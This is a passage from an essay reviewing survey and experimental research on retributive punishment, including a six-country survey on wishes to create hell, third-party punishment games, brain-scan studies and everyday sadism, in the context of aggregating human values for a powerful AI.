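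Mainstream theology gives believers a further reason not to build a hell. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how people with absolute moral certainty might misuse advanced AI, Althaus and colleagues point out that in both Christianity and Islam, God alone created hell and reserves judgment to himself. They know of no serious theologian who has ever proposed that humans should build one, and they expect that most would call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians also reject eternal torment, because they think God will eventually save everyone or because they think he destroys the unsaved. Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, likewise emphasizes mercy over retribution. Some believers apply the same reasoning to earthly punishment. Swift lists "punishment should be left to God" among the reasons that opponents of the death penalty gave Gallup in 2014.

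Althaus and colleagues still worry that a fanatic might ignore all this, for instance because he thinks he would honor his scripture by making its descriptions of the afterlife come true. They present this as speculation. They also quote Aquinas out of context on the delight of the saints.

People can also wish for hell without believing in it. Althaus and colleagues mention that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which Hitler suffers as if in hell. Sapolsky is known for his compassionate view of human behavior, and having a fantasy is different from wanting someone to carry it out. He might disown the impulse on reflection, as Yudkowsky's Fred disowned his hatred. A survey with questions only about religion would miss people who have such a wish and stand by it.

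### Asking people whether to create hell

Althaus and colleagues asked people directly whether they want wrongdoers to suffer. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries: the United States, where most people are Christian; the United Kingdom and China, where most are atheist or agnostic; and Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where most are Muslim. They analyzed only 1,084 of the responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible year of birth, or gave figures that were far from adding up.

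Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The "create hell" statement was that if hell did not exist, or no longer existed, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The "would create system" statement was that the participant would, if they could, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The "want system" statement was that the world should have such a system.

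People often agree with a dramatic statement without thinking much about it, so the researchers added two questions. They asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". They also asked what percentage of all people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever, which participants answered with a slider from 0 to 100.

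The researchers counted a participant as "consistent and concerning" on a statement only if they agreed with it (a rating of at least five out of seven), chose "Forever", and moved the slider to 1 percent or more. This excluded people who agreed that we should create hell but thought millions of years would be long enough, and people who liked the idea of punishing "deserving people" but thought nobody deserved unbearable pain forever.

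| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

A country's majority religion does not explain this pattern. Pakistan is mostly Muslim but is in the same group as the US and the UK, while China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the same group as Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

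In the slider responses alone, more than half of the participants thought that at least 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the figure at 7 percent or higher. Althaus and colleagues conclude that many participants would apply the punishment broadly, and not just to a few of history's greatest villains. This is probably right about the quarter who chose 7 percent or more, but less certain for those who chose 1 percent. If the slider moved in whole percentages, 1 percent was the smallest answer above zero, so a participant who wanted eternal pain only for Hitler and a few others like him had no way to say so.

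### Did participants mean it?

Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are notoriously unreliable, and they hope that participants would not act on their answers. Online survey takers are not representative of their countries. Some click through quickly to earn more per hour, and a phrase like "evil people" may sound stronger or weaker in translation. Many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and far more people agreed with individual statements than met the full test, especially in the non-Western countries.

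The samples are also small. After the exclusions, an average of about 180 people per country remained, so a result near 15 percent could be off by about five points in either direction from chance alone.

In an online discussion with the researchers about careless answers, one reader questioned a table in which a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 58 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. He found this so implausible that he thought the researchers had mixed up their data or many people had answered at random. One of the researchers replied that the table included nearly everyone who took the survey, however carelessly they had answered. Among the Chinese participants who passed the checks, a quarter said at least 10 percent.

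The correction raised a new worry. If removing careless participants changed the Chinese figure that much, carelessness must have been more common in China than in the US or the UK, and more careless participants may have passed the checks there. One suggestion was to estimate carelessness from how fast people answered, but the co-author who analyzed the data said this was impossible because the researchers had not recorded times for individual questions. She argued that the main measure already protects against random answers, since a person has to pick the last of eleven options on one question and give matching answers on two others. She added that the share of participants who met the full test stayed about the same when the researchers put back everyone they had excluded for failing checks.

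Her first argument is strong. A person who clicked at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and almost always choose 1 percent or more. The chance of giving all three answers is about 4 percent, so random clicking cannot produce 11 percent, let alone 25.

Her second argument is weaker than it looks. The researchers had excluded almost two-thirds of their participants. If those people had been clicking at random, putting them back should have cut the result roughly in half. It barely moved, which suggests that the excluded participants met the test about as often as the careful ones did. Some may have held the same views, but others may have had a habit of agreeing with everything and choosing the most extreme option, which here meant agreeing with the statement, picking "Forever" and pushing the slider to the right. The attention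 checks would catch some of them, but the main measure would count the rest as wanting hell.

The difference between the two groups of countries is the least reliable result, because differences in translation or in how people tend to answer surveys could account for some of it. The figures for the US and the UK are more credible. They are lower but still about three times what random clicking would produce, and careless answering is less of a concern for them.

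### Limited and unlimited punishment

The death penalty polls and the six-country survey used different questions and different respondents, so they cannot be combined into one scale of harshness, but they do suggest how harsh most people want punishment to be. About three-quarters of the American voters in the 2019 survey wanted some murderers to die, and half of those wanted this only for the worst murders. Many death penalty supporters in other polls said they favored it because murderers deserve it, whether or not it deters anyone. The punishment they want is severe, but it ends with the criminal's death, and most people do not want every killer to die.

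A minority of people say they want punishment that never ends. The true size of this minority is unknown, but even a small one would matter in a bargain where everyone on earth has a delegate. The lowest "create hell" result was 11 percent. If more than half of that is noise, and only 5 percent of humanity really holds the view, that would still be about 400 million people.

It is unclear whether these people have retributive preferences in the sense that Ruth does. They chose statements about "evil" and "deserving" people, and would presumably spare innocent people if they could always identify them. But unlike Ruth, they set no upper limit on the suffering they want. Under the "create hell" statement, all evil people would also receive the same endless punishment, whereas the voters in 2019 distinguished between one murder and another. A participant could reply that some wrongs are so terrible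 that only eternal pain is proportionate, and some may sincerely believe this. Others may simply enjoy the thought of it, since participants who scored higher on a measure of sadism were somewhat more likely to want hell created.

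## What do people want when they punish on behalf of strangers?

A person can tell a pollster that evil people deserve eternal pain without having to act on it. Economists have studied the wish to punish by making people pay to do it. They give a bystander money and let him spend part of it to make a stranger who has treated someone else badly poorer. The bystander gets nothing in return, so the amount he spends indicates how much he wants the wrongdoer to be worse off.

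### The third-party punishment game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published the standard version of this game in 2004. They had 66 students in Zurich play it once by computer, in groups of three, without learning who the others were. Player A starts with 100 points, player B with none and player C with 50. A decides how much to give B, in steps of ten up to an even split of 50. C can then spend points to reduce A's, and each point C spends removes three of A's. Each point left at the end is worth 0.3 Swiss francs.

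Suppose A gives nothing. If C also does nothing, A ends with 100 points, B with none and C with 50. If C spends 14 points punishing A, A ends with 58, B with none and C with 36. The points C spends do not go to B, and C will not deal with A again, so a C who cared only about his own money would never punish.

At each level below an even split, about 60 percent of the Cs punished. Averaged over all 22 Cs, C spent 14 points when A gave nothing and almost none when A gave half. A therefore gained 50 points by keeping everything and lost 42 to punishment, which left him 8 points better off than if he had split evenly. But since about 40 percent of the Cs spent nothing, the others must have spent about 23 points each and taken about 70 from A. That left a selfish A with about 30 points, fewer than the 50 a fair A kept, so these Cs more than cancelled the unfair gain.

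Envy could explain that figure without any thought of desert. A C who hated having less than A would spend 25 points, which would leave both with 25. Fehr and Fischbacher's second game makes this explanation less convincing. Two players each hold 10 points and can keep them or send them to each other, and the researchers triple whatever they send. Of the 24 Cs who watched, 11 punished a player who kept his points while his partner sent hers. Only five punished when both players kept their points, and they spent much less. Those five had no reason for envy, because C was then richer than either player. The Cs also treated keeping the points as worse when it exploited a partner who had sent hers, as Ruth would.

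Not everyone behaved like Ruth. In another version of the game, players could punish someone in a different pair. Seven of 46 paid to punish a player who had cooperated with a cooperating partner. Six of the 15 players who had kept their own points punished a stranger for keeping his when his partner cooperated. A retributivist in their place would have to admit deserving a fine too, but the game didn't require players to admit this.

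Victims also punished much more than outsiders did. A player whose partner kept his points spent an average of 8.4 points on punishing him, while an outsider spent an average of 3.1 on punishing someone who had done the same to a cooperating partner. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, report the same difference in their experiments. They add that greed may have been profitable in Fehr and Fischbacher's games only because just one third party could punish it.

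### The game in fifteen societies

Students in Zurich are a narrow sample. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game in 15 populations on five continents, including herders in Kenya, foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and city dwellers in Ghana. They tested 1,762 adults across this game and two related ones. They set the stakes at a day's local wage, had fluent speakers explain the rules in a local language, and let people play only after answering test questions correctly.

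They also simplified C's choice. If the stake is 100 dollars, C gets 50 and can either do nothing or pay 10 to take 30 from A. When A gives B 10 dollars and C punishes, A ends up with 60 dollars, B with 10 and C with 40.

Two-thirds of the Cs were willing to pay to punish an A who gave nothing. The share was about 28 percent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished more often as the division became less equal. Differences between populations accounted for 38 percent of the variation in how unfair a division had to be before C punished it. Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for only 11 percent. The society itself seems to matter, so a bargain among all of humanity would include some peoples who care much more than others about punishing strangers.

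Populations that punished more also gave more to strangers in a separate game in which nobody could punish them for keeping everything. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that third-party punishers are mostly people who like to hurt others. But the correlation is across the averages of 14 populations, so it cannot show that the individuals who punished were the generous ones.

Another of their games, the ultimatum game, shows that people who give up money to harm someone are not always seeking retribution. In this game, B can reject A's offer, and then neither gets anything. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people rejected offers for being too generous, and in two of those six, about half or more rejected an offer of the entire stake. A does not deserve punishment for offering everything. B may have rejected the offer to avoid being in A's debt, but an observer who saw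 only the payoffs would have recorded the rejection as punishment.

In a British Psychological Society summary of the research, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby cautions that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other, so they would almost never have punished anyone anonymously. People playing an anonymous game may therefore still respond as if someone were watching, or as if they would meet A again.

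### Desert or deterrence?

Even a C who is sure he will never meet A again may want to teach him not to cheat other people. Dora and Ruth could both spend 14 points on punishing a selfish A, so the game alone does not distinguish them. But they would look for different facts about a crime. Dora needs to know how likely criminals are to get away with it, because a crime that the police rarely solve needs a harsher sentence to deter people as much. She also needs to know how many people will hear about the sentence. Ruth wants to know how much harm the criminal did and why he did it.

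*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) used this difference to test people's motives. In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. Some read about a man who embezzled money, and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, the crime was always embezzlement, but the man either passed the money to his company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The researchers also varied whether the crime was hard to detect or whether the sentence would attract publicity.

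The facts that matter to Ruth had a large effect, raising the average recommendation from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale of severity, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The facts that matter to Dora had almost no effect. In a second experiment, 329 students noticed these facts, correctly reporting which crimes were hard to detect and likely to get publicity, but ignored them when they chose a sentence.

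Part of this result is less decisive, because toxic dumping is more important to prevent than embezzlement, which gives Dora a reason to punish it more too. The comparison between the two embezzlers avoids this problem, because they commit the same crime for different reasons. The students still punished the gambler more, with an average of 4.5 against 3.7 for the other embezzler.

The researchers then asked 96 of the students in the second experiment to sentence the same criminal twice more, once based only on what the criminal deserved and once only to deter crime. The sentences based on desert averaged 3.7, almost the same as the 3.8 the students had given spontaneously. The deterrent sentences averaged 4.8, and the students raised them whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seemed to equate deterrence with harsher punishment.

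In a third experiment, 351 students read about a company that had discovered embezzlement but not caught the embezzler. They wanted it to spend more on preventing future crimes than on catching him, so they cared about prevention. But they did not want it to spend more on prevention when the crime was hard to detect, and they wanted it to spend slightly more when the embezzler's motives were worse.

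The same three researchers had already tested another practical motive, the wish to lock up people who are likely to reoffend. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), they report that participants gave longer sentences for more serious crimes but ignored how likely the criminal was to reoffend.

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, let participants choose which facts to learn before they passed sentence. According to Science News' *Why people punish*, 97 percent of the 42 participants in one of his studies chose information relevant to retribution. The British Psychological Society reports that in another study, Carlsmith gave students randomly selected facts, and those who received facts about what the offender deserved tended to be more confident in their sentences.

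Most of these participants were students, but Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar gap between words and decisions in two nationally representative samples. In the abstract, people supported laws based on deterrence, but they rejected the consequences of those laws. *Why Do We Punish?* also cites an older finding that people who favored the death penalty as a deterrent did not change their minds when researchers gave them evidence that it deters nobody. Many people who talk like Dora are therefore closer to Ruth by the test that separates the two.

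These experiments are good evidence that blame determines how severely people punish, but weaker evidence that people want offenders to suffer, because the students could respond to a worse crime only with a longer sentence. Someone who wanted to express stronger condemnation had to ask for more time in jail.

### Punishment in secret

If people punish to send a message, they should lose interest when the wrongdoer will never receive it. In earlier experiments, the person punished could expect to find out, so nobody could tell whether participants wanted him to be worse off or wanted to tell him something. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer and his colleagues described this problem in 2013 and called it the communication confound. Their own studies suggested that people favor punishment even when the wrongdoer will not know about it.

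*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) uses a game to separate the desire for vengeance from the desire to deter. A punisher and a bystander each have five francs and can entrust the money to a third player, the trustee. The researchers multiply whatever the trustee receives by a number between two and six. The trustee then returns none of it, a quarter or half. The punisher gets another five francs, and each franc he spends on punishment takes two from the trustee.

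In some rounds the trustee decides how much to return to the punisher, who is the victim if he gets nothing back. In others the trustee decides how much to return to the bystander, and the punisher is a third party. In both cases a computer decides the other player's return.

In open rounds, the trustee learns from a letter whether the punisher fined him and by how much. In hidden rounds he never finds out, and he cannot work it out from his final payment because he does not know what number the researchers multiplied the money by or how much the computer returned. The punishers knew all this and had to pass a quiz on it before they began.

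In other rounds, the computer made all the returns, so a trustee might end up rich at someone's expense without having chosen to. Each motive for punishment would therefore produce a different pattern.

| Motive | Trustee chose and will learn of the fine | Trustee chose and will never learn of it | Computer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Larger fine if he returned nothing | No difference | No difference |
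| Retribution | Larger fine if he returned nothing | Larger fine if he returned nothing | No difference |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Larger fine if he returned nothing | Larger fine if he returned nothing | Larger fine if he got to keep everything |

The 111 male punishers each played 54 rounds against different people. Even in secret, they fined trustees more for returning nothing than for returning half. Both victims and third parties did this, although the result was weaker for third parties. Third parties were clearly more likely to punish an unfair trustee in secret than a fair one, but the difference in how much they spent fell just short of statistical significance. They also spent more on secretly punishing a trustee who had chosen to return nothing than one for whom the computer had chosen it. Spite and dislike of inequality therefore cannot explain all of the hidden punishment.

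People punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out about the punishment. Some of them may have wanted to teach him the norm. Crockett and colleagues point out that others may have wanted him to feel bad about the fine as well as lose the money, and punishment he knew about would satisfy that retributive wish more fully.

After the game, the punishers rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence tended to spend more when the trustee would learn of the fine, but ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much people punished in secret. People may be unaware of their retributive motive or unwilling to admit to it. Many supporters of the death penalty tell pollsters that murderers deserve to die, so people are perhaps more comfortable admitting a retributive wish when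 the crime is terrible than when a stranger has kept a few francs.

Hidden punishment is the best evidence here that some people want a wrongdoer to be worse off for its own sake. But the trustee never knows that he received less money in the mail than he would have. He feels no shame or fear, and he may be pleased with what he got. The punishers therefore paid to make him poorer, which doesn't by itself show that they wanted him to suffer. Some of them may have felt only that he had no right to the money.

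### Does the wrongdoer have to understand?

In 2009, the psychologists Mario Gollwitzer and Markus Denzler tested whether avengers are satisfied just by seeing the offender suffer or also need the offender to understand why. They had participants lose out to an unfair partner, who then suffered either because the participant took revenge or by chance. Afterward, they measured how readily participants recognized words related to aggression, on the theory that such words come to mind less easily once a person has achieved an aggressive goal. The results supported the second possibility, as revenge seemed to satisfy participants when the partner signaled that he understood why they had taken it.

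An avenger who wants this would get little satisfaction from the burglar's fall on the ice. The finding is also evidence against treating most revenge as sadism, since a person who enjoys the suffering itself would not need an explanation.

In 2014, Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Gollwitzer extended this idea in three studies that varied how an offender responded after the victim had punished him. Victims were more satisfied if he acknowledged that they had meant to punish him, and most satisfied if he also showed that his attitude toward the wrong had improved. Funk and her colleagues concluded that punishment by itself is neither satisfying nor unsatisfying, and that satisfaction depends largely on what the punishment communicates and how the offender responds.

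If they are right, many people who ask for an offender to suffer mainly want remorse and think suffering is how to get it. This would make their wishes much easier to fit into a bargain. But the participants in these experiments were victims, who have a stronger personal interest in the offender's acknowledgment than a third party like Ruth, who has none. In the studies by Funk and her colleagues, the offender also responded only after he had been punished, so the studies show that remorse makes punishment more satisfying, but not that people would accept remorse instead of punishment.

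The message studies are consistent with the hidden-punishment experiment. Crockett's punishers paid more when the trustee would learn of the fine, so they placed some value on the message, but they also paid something when the trustee would not find out. Gollwitzer and Denzler measured what satisfies people after they punish, while Crockett measured what people will pay to punish. These can differ because people often want things that turn out to disappoint them.

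*What Does Revenge Want?* (McCullough, 2015) argues that the purpose of revenge is deterrence. This is plausible as an account of how the desire evolved, because people who took revenge may have suffered fewer attacks. But a desire can evolve for one purpose and aim at something else. People eat sweet things because they like the taste, whether or not they need the energy. Similarly, punishers may have inherited a desire to make cheats worse off because acting on it once deterred cheating, and may still act on it when the cheat will never know about the punishment.

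### Punishing the wrongdoer or helping the victim

In Fehr and Fischbacher's first game, C could punish A or do nothing, but could not give B anything. Someone who was upset about the unfair division and mainly wanted to put things right might have punished A for lack of a better option.

In 2014, Oriel FeldmanHall and her colleagues gave people who had received an unfair offer more options than the standard games do. These people preferred to compensate themselves and leave the other player alone, even when punishing him would have cost them nothing. When people can repair the harm, they seem to want punishment less than the standard games suggest.

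But when participants in the same experiments decided on behalf of someone else, they shifted toward the most punitive option, which reversed the unfair division, giving the victim the larger share and the unfair player the smaller one. This option helps the victim as much as it hurts the unfair player, so choosing it does not show that participants wanted the unfair player's loss for its own sake. Still, they could have compensated the victim without taking money from the unfair player, and many chose not to. The result differs from Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that outsiders punish less than victims, perhaps because victims in the standard game cannot recover any of their loss.

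*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* reports, from 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants, that people see those who compensate victims as better partners than those who punish wrongdoers. In these studies, even people who would rather punish preferred a partner who compensates. A participant who thinks others might judge her could therefore choose compensation while still wanting the wrongdoer punished.

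Compensation may also work about as well as punishment for someone who only wants better behavior. Shen, Cai and Wu (2025), in *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior*, combined the results of experiments with 10,289 participants. They found that intervention by third parties makes people behave considerably better toward others, especially when it is strong and likely to happen. The type of intervention made no statistically significant difference. This gives Dora less reason to insist on punishment, though it doesn't prove that all types work equally well.

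### Does the game exaggerate how much people punish?

Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued in 2013 that the standard experiments provided weaker evidence of third-party punishment than had been claimed. One of their concerns was that researchers collected decisions in advance. Fehr and Fischbacher, like Henrich and his colleagues, asked each C what he would do for every amount A might give. C was therefore predicting his reaction to an insult he had not yet seen, and people often expect to be angrier than they turn out to be.

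Pedersen and his colleagues ran an experiment that avoided this and other possible distortions. Victims of unfair treatment still punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses reported more envy of the unfair player's gains than moral anger. A second experiment supported the idea that people who only imagine an unfair act overestimate how angry it would make them.

Fehr and Fischbacher had anticipated part of this objection. They said that deciding in advance might dampen people's emotions, which would lead to too little punishment rather than too much. They also cited earlier experiments in which deciding in advance made no difference. Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand tested the objection in 2016. They varied whether C decided in advance and how much money C had, since a poorer C has more reason for envy. Neither change significantly affected how much people punished,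 and punishment was associated with anger rather than envy.

The main objection doesn't apply to Crockett's experiment either, because her punishers responded to one actual decision at a time. But they did this 54 times in a row, which may have encouraged them to treat the rounds differently because the researchers seemed to expect it. Her third parties were also not pure bystanders, since they had entrusted money to the same trustee.

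Krasnow et al. (2016) offer a different explanation, in which third-party punishment is real but fairly self-interested. When their participants did not know how a wrongdoer would treat them, they inferred it from how he treated others, and this inference predicted whether they punished him. When they did know, they relied on that knowledge instead. A bystander who punishes a cheat may therefore be thinking partly of how the cheat will treat him in future. This would help explain why victims punish more than outsiders. The explanation fits less well with punishment that the wrongdoer never discovers, since that cannot teach him to treat the punisher better.

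Researchers were still arguing about this in 2026. *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues for moral commitment over strategic self-interest. One possible source of such a commitment is the belief that the world generally gives people what they deserve, but a meta-analysis from the same year gives this idea only slight support. In *The effects of belief in a just world on third-party punishment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 93 results from 15,772 participants and found that people who hold this belief tend to punish more. The correlation is only 0.08, so the belief accounts for less than one percent of the differences in how much people punish. This is little evidence against retribution, since people can want wrongdoers to get what they deserve while believing that wrongdoers usually escape it.

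Even if Pedersen and his colleagues are right that people overestimate their anger, their objection matters less for a value bargain than for a theory of evolution, because the parties to a bargain would also be deciding in advance what should happen to wrongdoers they have never met. If they overestimate their anger, they will want too much punishment in the bargain as well. An idealized delegate who predicted her own feelings accurately might ask for less.

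### From small fines to severe suffering

The sums in these games were small, and nobody was in pain. In Zurich, a player A who gave nothing was fined 12.60 francs on average, about ten US dollars at the time. In the fifteen societies, a punisher could take 30 percent of a day's wage, and Crockett's punishers could take at most ten francs.

Even with only a few francs at stake, experiments can show whether people treat a guilty trustee differently from an innocent one and whether they punish a greedier act more. On both points, most punishers behaved as a retributive preference requires. We can reasonably expect some of this to hold for serious crimes too, because the Princeton students showed a similar sensitivity to blame when they imagined sending people to jail.

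A fine doesn't show how much suffering the punisher wants, or when her sympathy would stop her. Someone who would fine a cheat ten dollars might be horrified at the idea of having him beaten. But keeping a few francs is a very minor wrong, and she might want a murderer to suffer terribly. Seubert and Böckler (2025), in *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity*, found that people judge third-party punishers differently depending on the type and severity of the punishment, which is another reason not to extend a result about fines to harsher punishments.

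The games are also poorly suited to finding an upper limit on how much punishment people want. In Zurich, a C who spent all 50 of his points could have left A owing money, yet no player ended up with a loss. Players in C's role might have held back to keep the punishment proportionate, but they might equally have wanted to keep their own points, which they had to spend to punish A. A powerful AI could make punishment almost free for the people who ask for it, and the experiments cannot show whether those people would still hold back.

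A fine also doesn't show whether the person who imposed it enjoyed doing so. Simon might make the same decisions as Ruth, paying to punish only the guilty, because hurting an innocent stranger would embarrass him in front of the researchers.

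## Can the two motives be told apart in real people?

Simon can copy Ruth's choices in a laboratory game, so anyone designing a filter on motives needs other evidence. This might include what people feel when they punish, or how they treat people who have done nothing wrong.

### Do people enjoy punishing?

De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), scanned men's brains while they decided whether to punish someone who had cheated them. Player A could send 10 units of money to player B, and the researchers quadrupled the amount. B then had 50 units and could return half or keep everything. If B kept everything, A had one minute to decide how many punishment points to give B, up to 20.

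Each A went through four versions of this. In one, every point cost A one unit and took two from B. In another, the points still took two from B but cost A nothing. In a third, the points were symbolic and took nothing from anyone. In the last, the points again cost A, but a random device had made B's decision.

All 14 men in the analysis punished B when doing so was free, and 12 did when they had to pay. When the random device had chosen, only three took any money from B, and they took little. In the scans, the caudate nucleus, a brain region that responds to rewards such as money and cocaine, was more active when A wanted to punish B and could really do so than when the punishment was only symbolic or B was not responsible.

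Eleven of the men imposed the maximum fine when punishing was free. Among them, those with the most caudate activity also spent the most on punishment when they had to pay for it. All 11 had imposed the same fine when it was free, so differences in punishment could not explain the differences in brain activity. De Quervain and his colleagues concluded that the activity reflected how much satisfaction each man expected from punishing.

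Fourteen is a small number, but the review *Neural components of altruistic punishment* reports that later studies also connect this part of the brain with costly punishment. It is less clear what the activity means. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* warns that activity in the striatum, the larger structure that includes the caudate, shows that the brain is reinforcing some behaviors over others, which does not necessarily mean the person feels pleasure. In the experiment reported in *Helping or punishing strangers*, the striatum was active both when people punished on behalf of a stranger and when they helped one. This kind of brain scan therefore cannot show whether a person is acting from cruelty, kindness or a wish for justice.

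De Quervain's players lost only money, but Singer, Seymour and colleagues used real pain in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006). Volunteers played a game with two people secretly working for the researchers, one of whom played fairly and the other unfairly. The volunteers then lay in a scanner and watched both people receive pain.

When the fair player was in pain, brain areas involved in feeling pain became active in both men and women. When the unfair player was in pain, this response was much weaker in men, and areas associated with reward became more active. The reward activity was stronger in men who expressed more desire for revenge. Women responded with empathy whether or not they liked the person, according to the British Psychological Society, and showed no reward activity when someone they disliked was hurt. The researchers cautioned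 that women might have responded differently if the punishment had been psychological or financial.

The men's response depended on how the other player had behaved, as Ruth's would. But sympathy might help stop a person from asking for too much punishment, and these men felt the least sympathy for the people they most wanted to punish. The men did not choose the pain, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have asked for.

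### Punishers who feel worse than they expected

People who punish because they expect to enjoy it may be disappointed. In Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert's *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), students played an investment game in which everyone gained if everyone contributed. Software secretly controlled the other players. One of them urged everyone to cooperate, then stopped contributing and finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

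Some students could then pay to fine her, and 14 out of 15 did. Afterward they rated their mood at 3.5 on average, on a scale where 7 was best. Students who were never told of a chance to punish averaged 4.8. A third group, who only imagined punishing her, predicted 4.5. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers were also thinking about her more than students who couldn't punish were. The researchers suggest that punishing her kept their anger alive, while the others could decide that the matter was trivial and move on. Yet every student who had the chance to punish believed they would have felt worse without that chance.

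These results are compatible with de Quervain's. Carlsmith and his colleagues point out that the scanner recorded the minute before the men decided, when they were looking forward to punishing. Carlsmith measured how people felt afterward.

The experiment has two weaknesses besides its small groups. Because almost everyone who could punish did so, the researchers could not separate the effect of punishing from the effect of having to think about it. The fines also averaged only $1.53, and the offense was minor. McCullough writes that successful revenge can feel as exhilarating as winning the Super Bowl, and the experiment does not rule this out for worse wrongs. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* argues that revenge may reduce a person's aggressive thoughts while making the same person's negative feelings worse.

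In a further experiment, some students saw another player fine the free rider. Their mood averaged 4.3, compared with 3.7 for students who could punish her themselves and 4.6 for students in a game without punishment. Those who watched were not significantly happier than those in the game without punishment, but they avoided most of the drop in mood found among students who could punish.

This matters for a value bargain because the AI would do the punishing. The people who asked for it would at most witness it, so they would not suffer emotionally as punishers do. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the related point that, with a powerful enough AI, having a wish carried out might take no more effort than answering a survey question.

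### Why pleasure is a poor test

People are usually pleased when they get what they want, whatever it is, so taking pleasure in a wrongdoer's punishment isn't enough reason for a designer to exclude someone. A father who wants his daughter to pass an exam is delighted when she does, and nobody concludes that he wanted her to pass for the sake of his own delight. Ruth's satisfaction at the burglar's sentence can follow from her wish in the same way.

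A better test is whether someone would still want the punishment if it brought no pleasure. A 2001 experiment described by Carlsmith and his colleagues comes close to this. Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Colleen Phillips made participants angry and then let them act aggressively toward the person responsible. Those who believed that venting anger improves one's mood were more aggressive, unless they thought they had taken a pill that would keep their mood from changing. Their extra aggression was therefore a way to feel better.

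Like Simon, these participants used someone else's discomfort to improve their own mood, although they may have wanted relief from anger rather than enjoyment. The pill removed only the difference between people who believed in venting and people who didn't, so some of their aggression may have had another motive. Carlsmith's experiment could provide a similar test if the researchers first told participants that punishing would make them feel worse. Anyone who still paid to punish would have a reason other than pleasure.

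In *Understanding Sadism*, Buhler (2025) rejects the distinction such tests are meant to draw. He defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, even if the person wants it only for those who deserve it and takes no pleasure in it. Ruth would then count as a sadist. Buhler acknowledges that this is broader than the usual meaning, but he chose it because a direct preference for suffering worries him most. The definition is reasonable for a study of where extreme suffering might come from, but it is a bad starting point for a filter because it would exclude Ruth before anyone had considered her reasons.

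### People who hurt the innocent for fun

Simon is easier to recognize when nobody deserves to suffer. Psychologists call the tendency of apparently normal people to enjoy hurting others "everyday sadism", and measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* (2013) describes two experiments in which Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested whether the answers predict behavior.

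In the first, 71 students had to choose an unpleasant job: grinding live bugs to death in a machine, helping someone else do it, cleaning toilets, or holding a hand in ice water. The bugs had names and the machine made crunching sounds, but the bugs escaped. Just over half of the students chose to kill or to help, and those with higher sadism scores were more likely to do so. High scorers reported less pleasure than other students whatever job they did, but those who chose to kill reported more than those who didn't. The researchers suggested that sadists may use cruelty to make up for feeling little pleasure in general.

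In the second experiment, students competed against an opponent in another room, who was really a computer program. Each time they won a round, they could blast him with loud noise. He never blasted them, but the high scorers still blasted him. Only they were willing to do a boring task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, to earn the chance. They worked to hurt someone who had done nothing to them, which Ruth would not do.

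Some games give people a similar opportunity. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) discusses antisocial punishment, in which players punish those who contribute most to the group. Stefan Pfattheicher and Simon Schindler have linked this behavior to everyday sadism. But a player may also punish a generous partner because he resents looking selfish beside her. Antisocial punishment is therefore better evidence that a player isn't trying to give people what they deserve than that he is a sadist.

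*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared the same people's choices across nine games. Some participants refused unfair offers made to them, punished people who were unfair to others, and were generous in games where they could simply be generous or not. Others refused unfair offers but did not punish on behalf of strangers, and behaved selfishly in the other games. A designer could therefore learn more about someone's motives by watching them in many situations than by watching them punish once.

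The questionnaires are harder to rely on. Buhler criticizes scales that include statements such as "Watching a fist-fight excites me", because a boxing fan could agree without wanting anyone to suffer. He accepts "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" as a good indicator, but the burglary victim's son might agree with that too. Simon would also have no reason to answer honestly if a high score meant the AI would ignore his wishes.

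### When sadists have a guilty target

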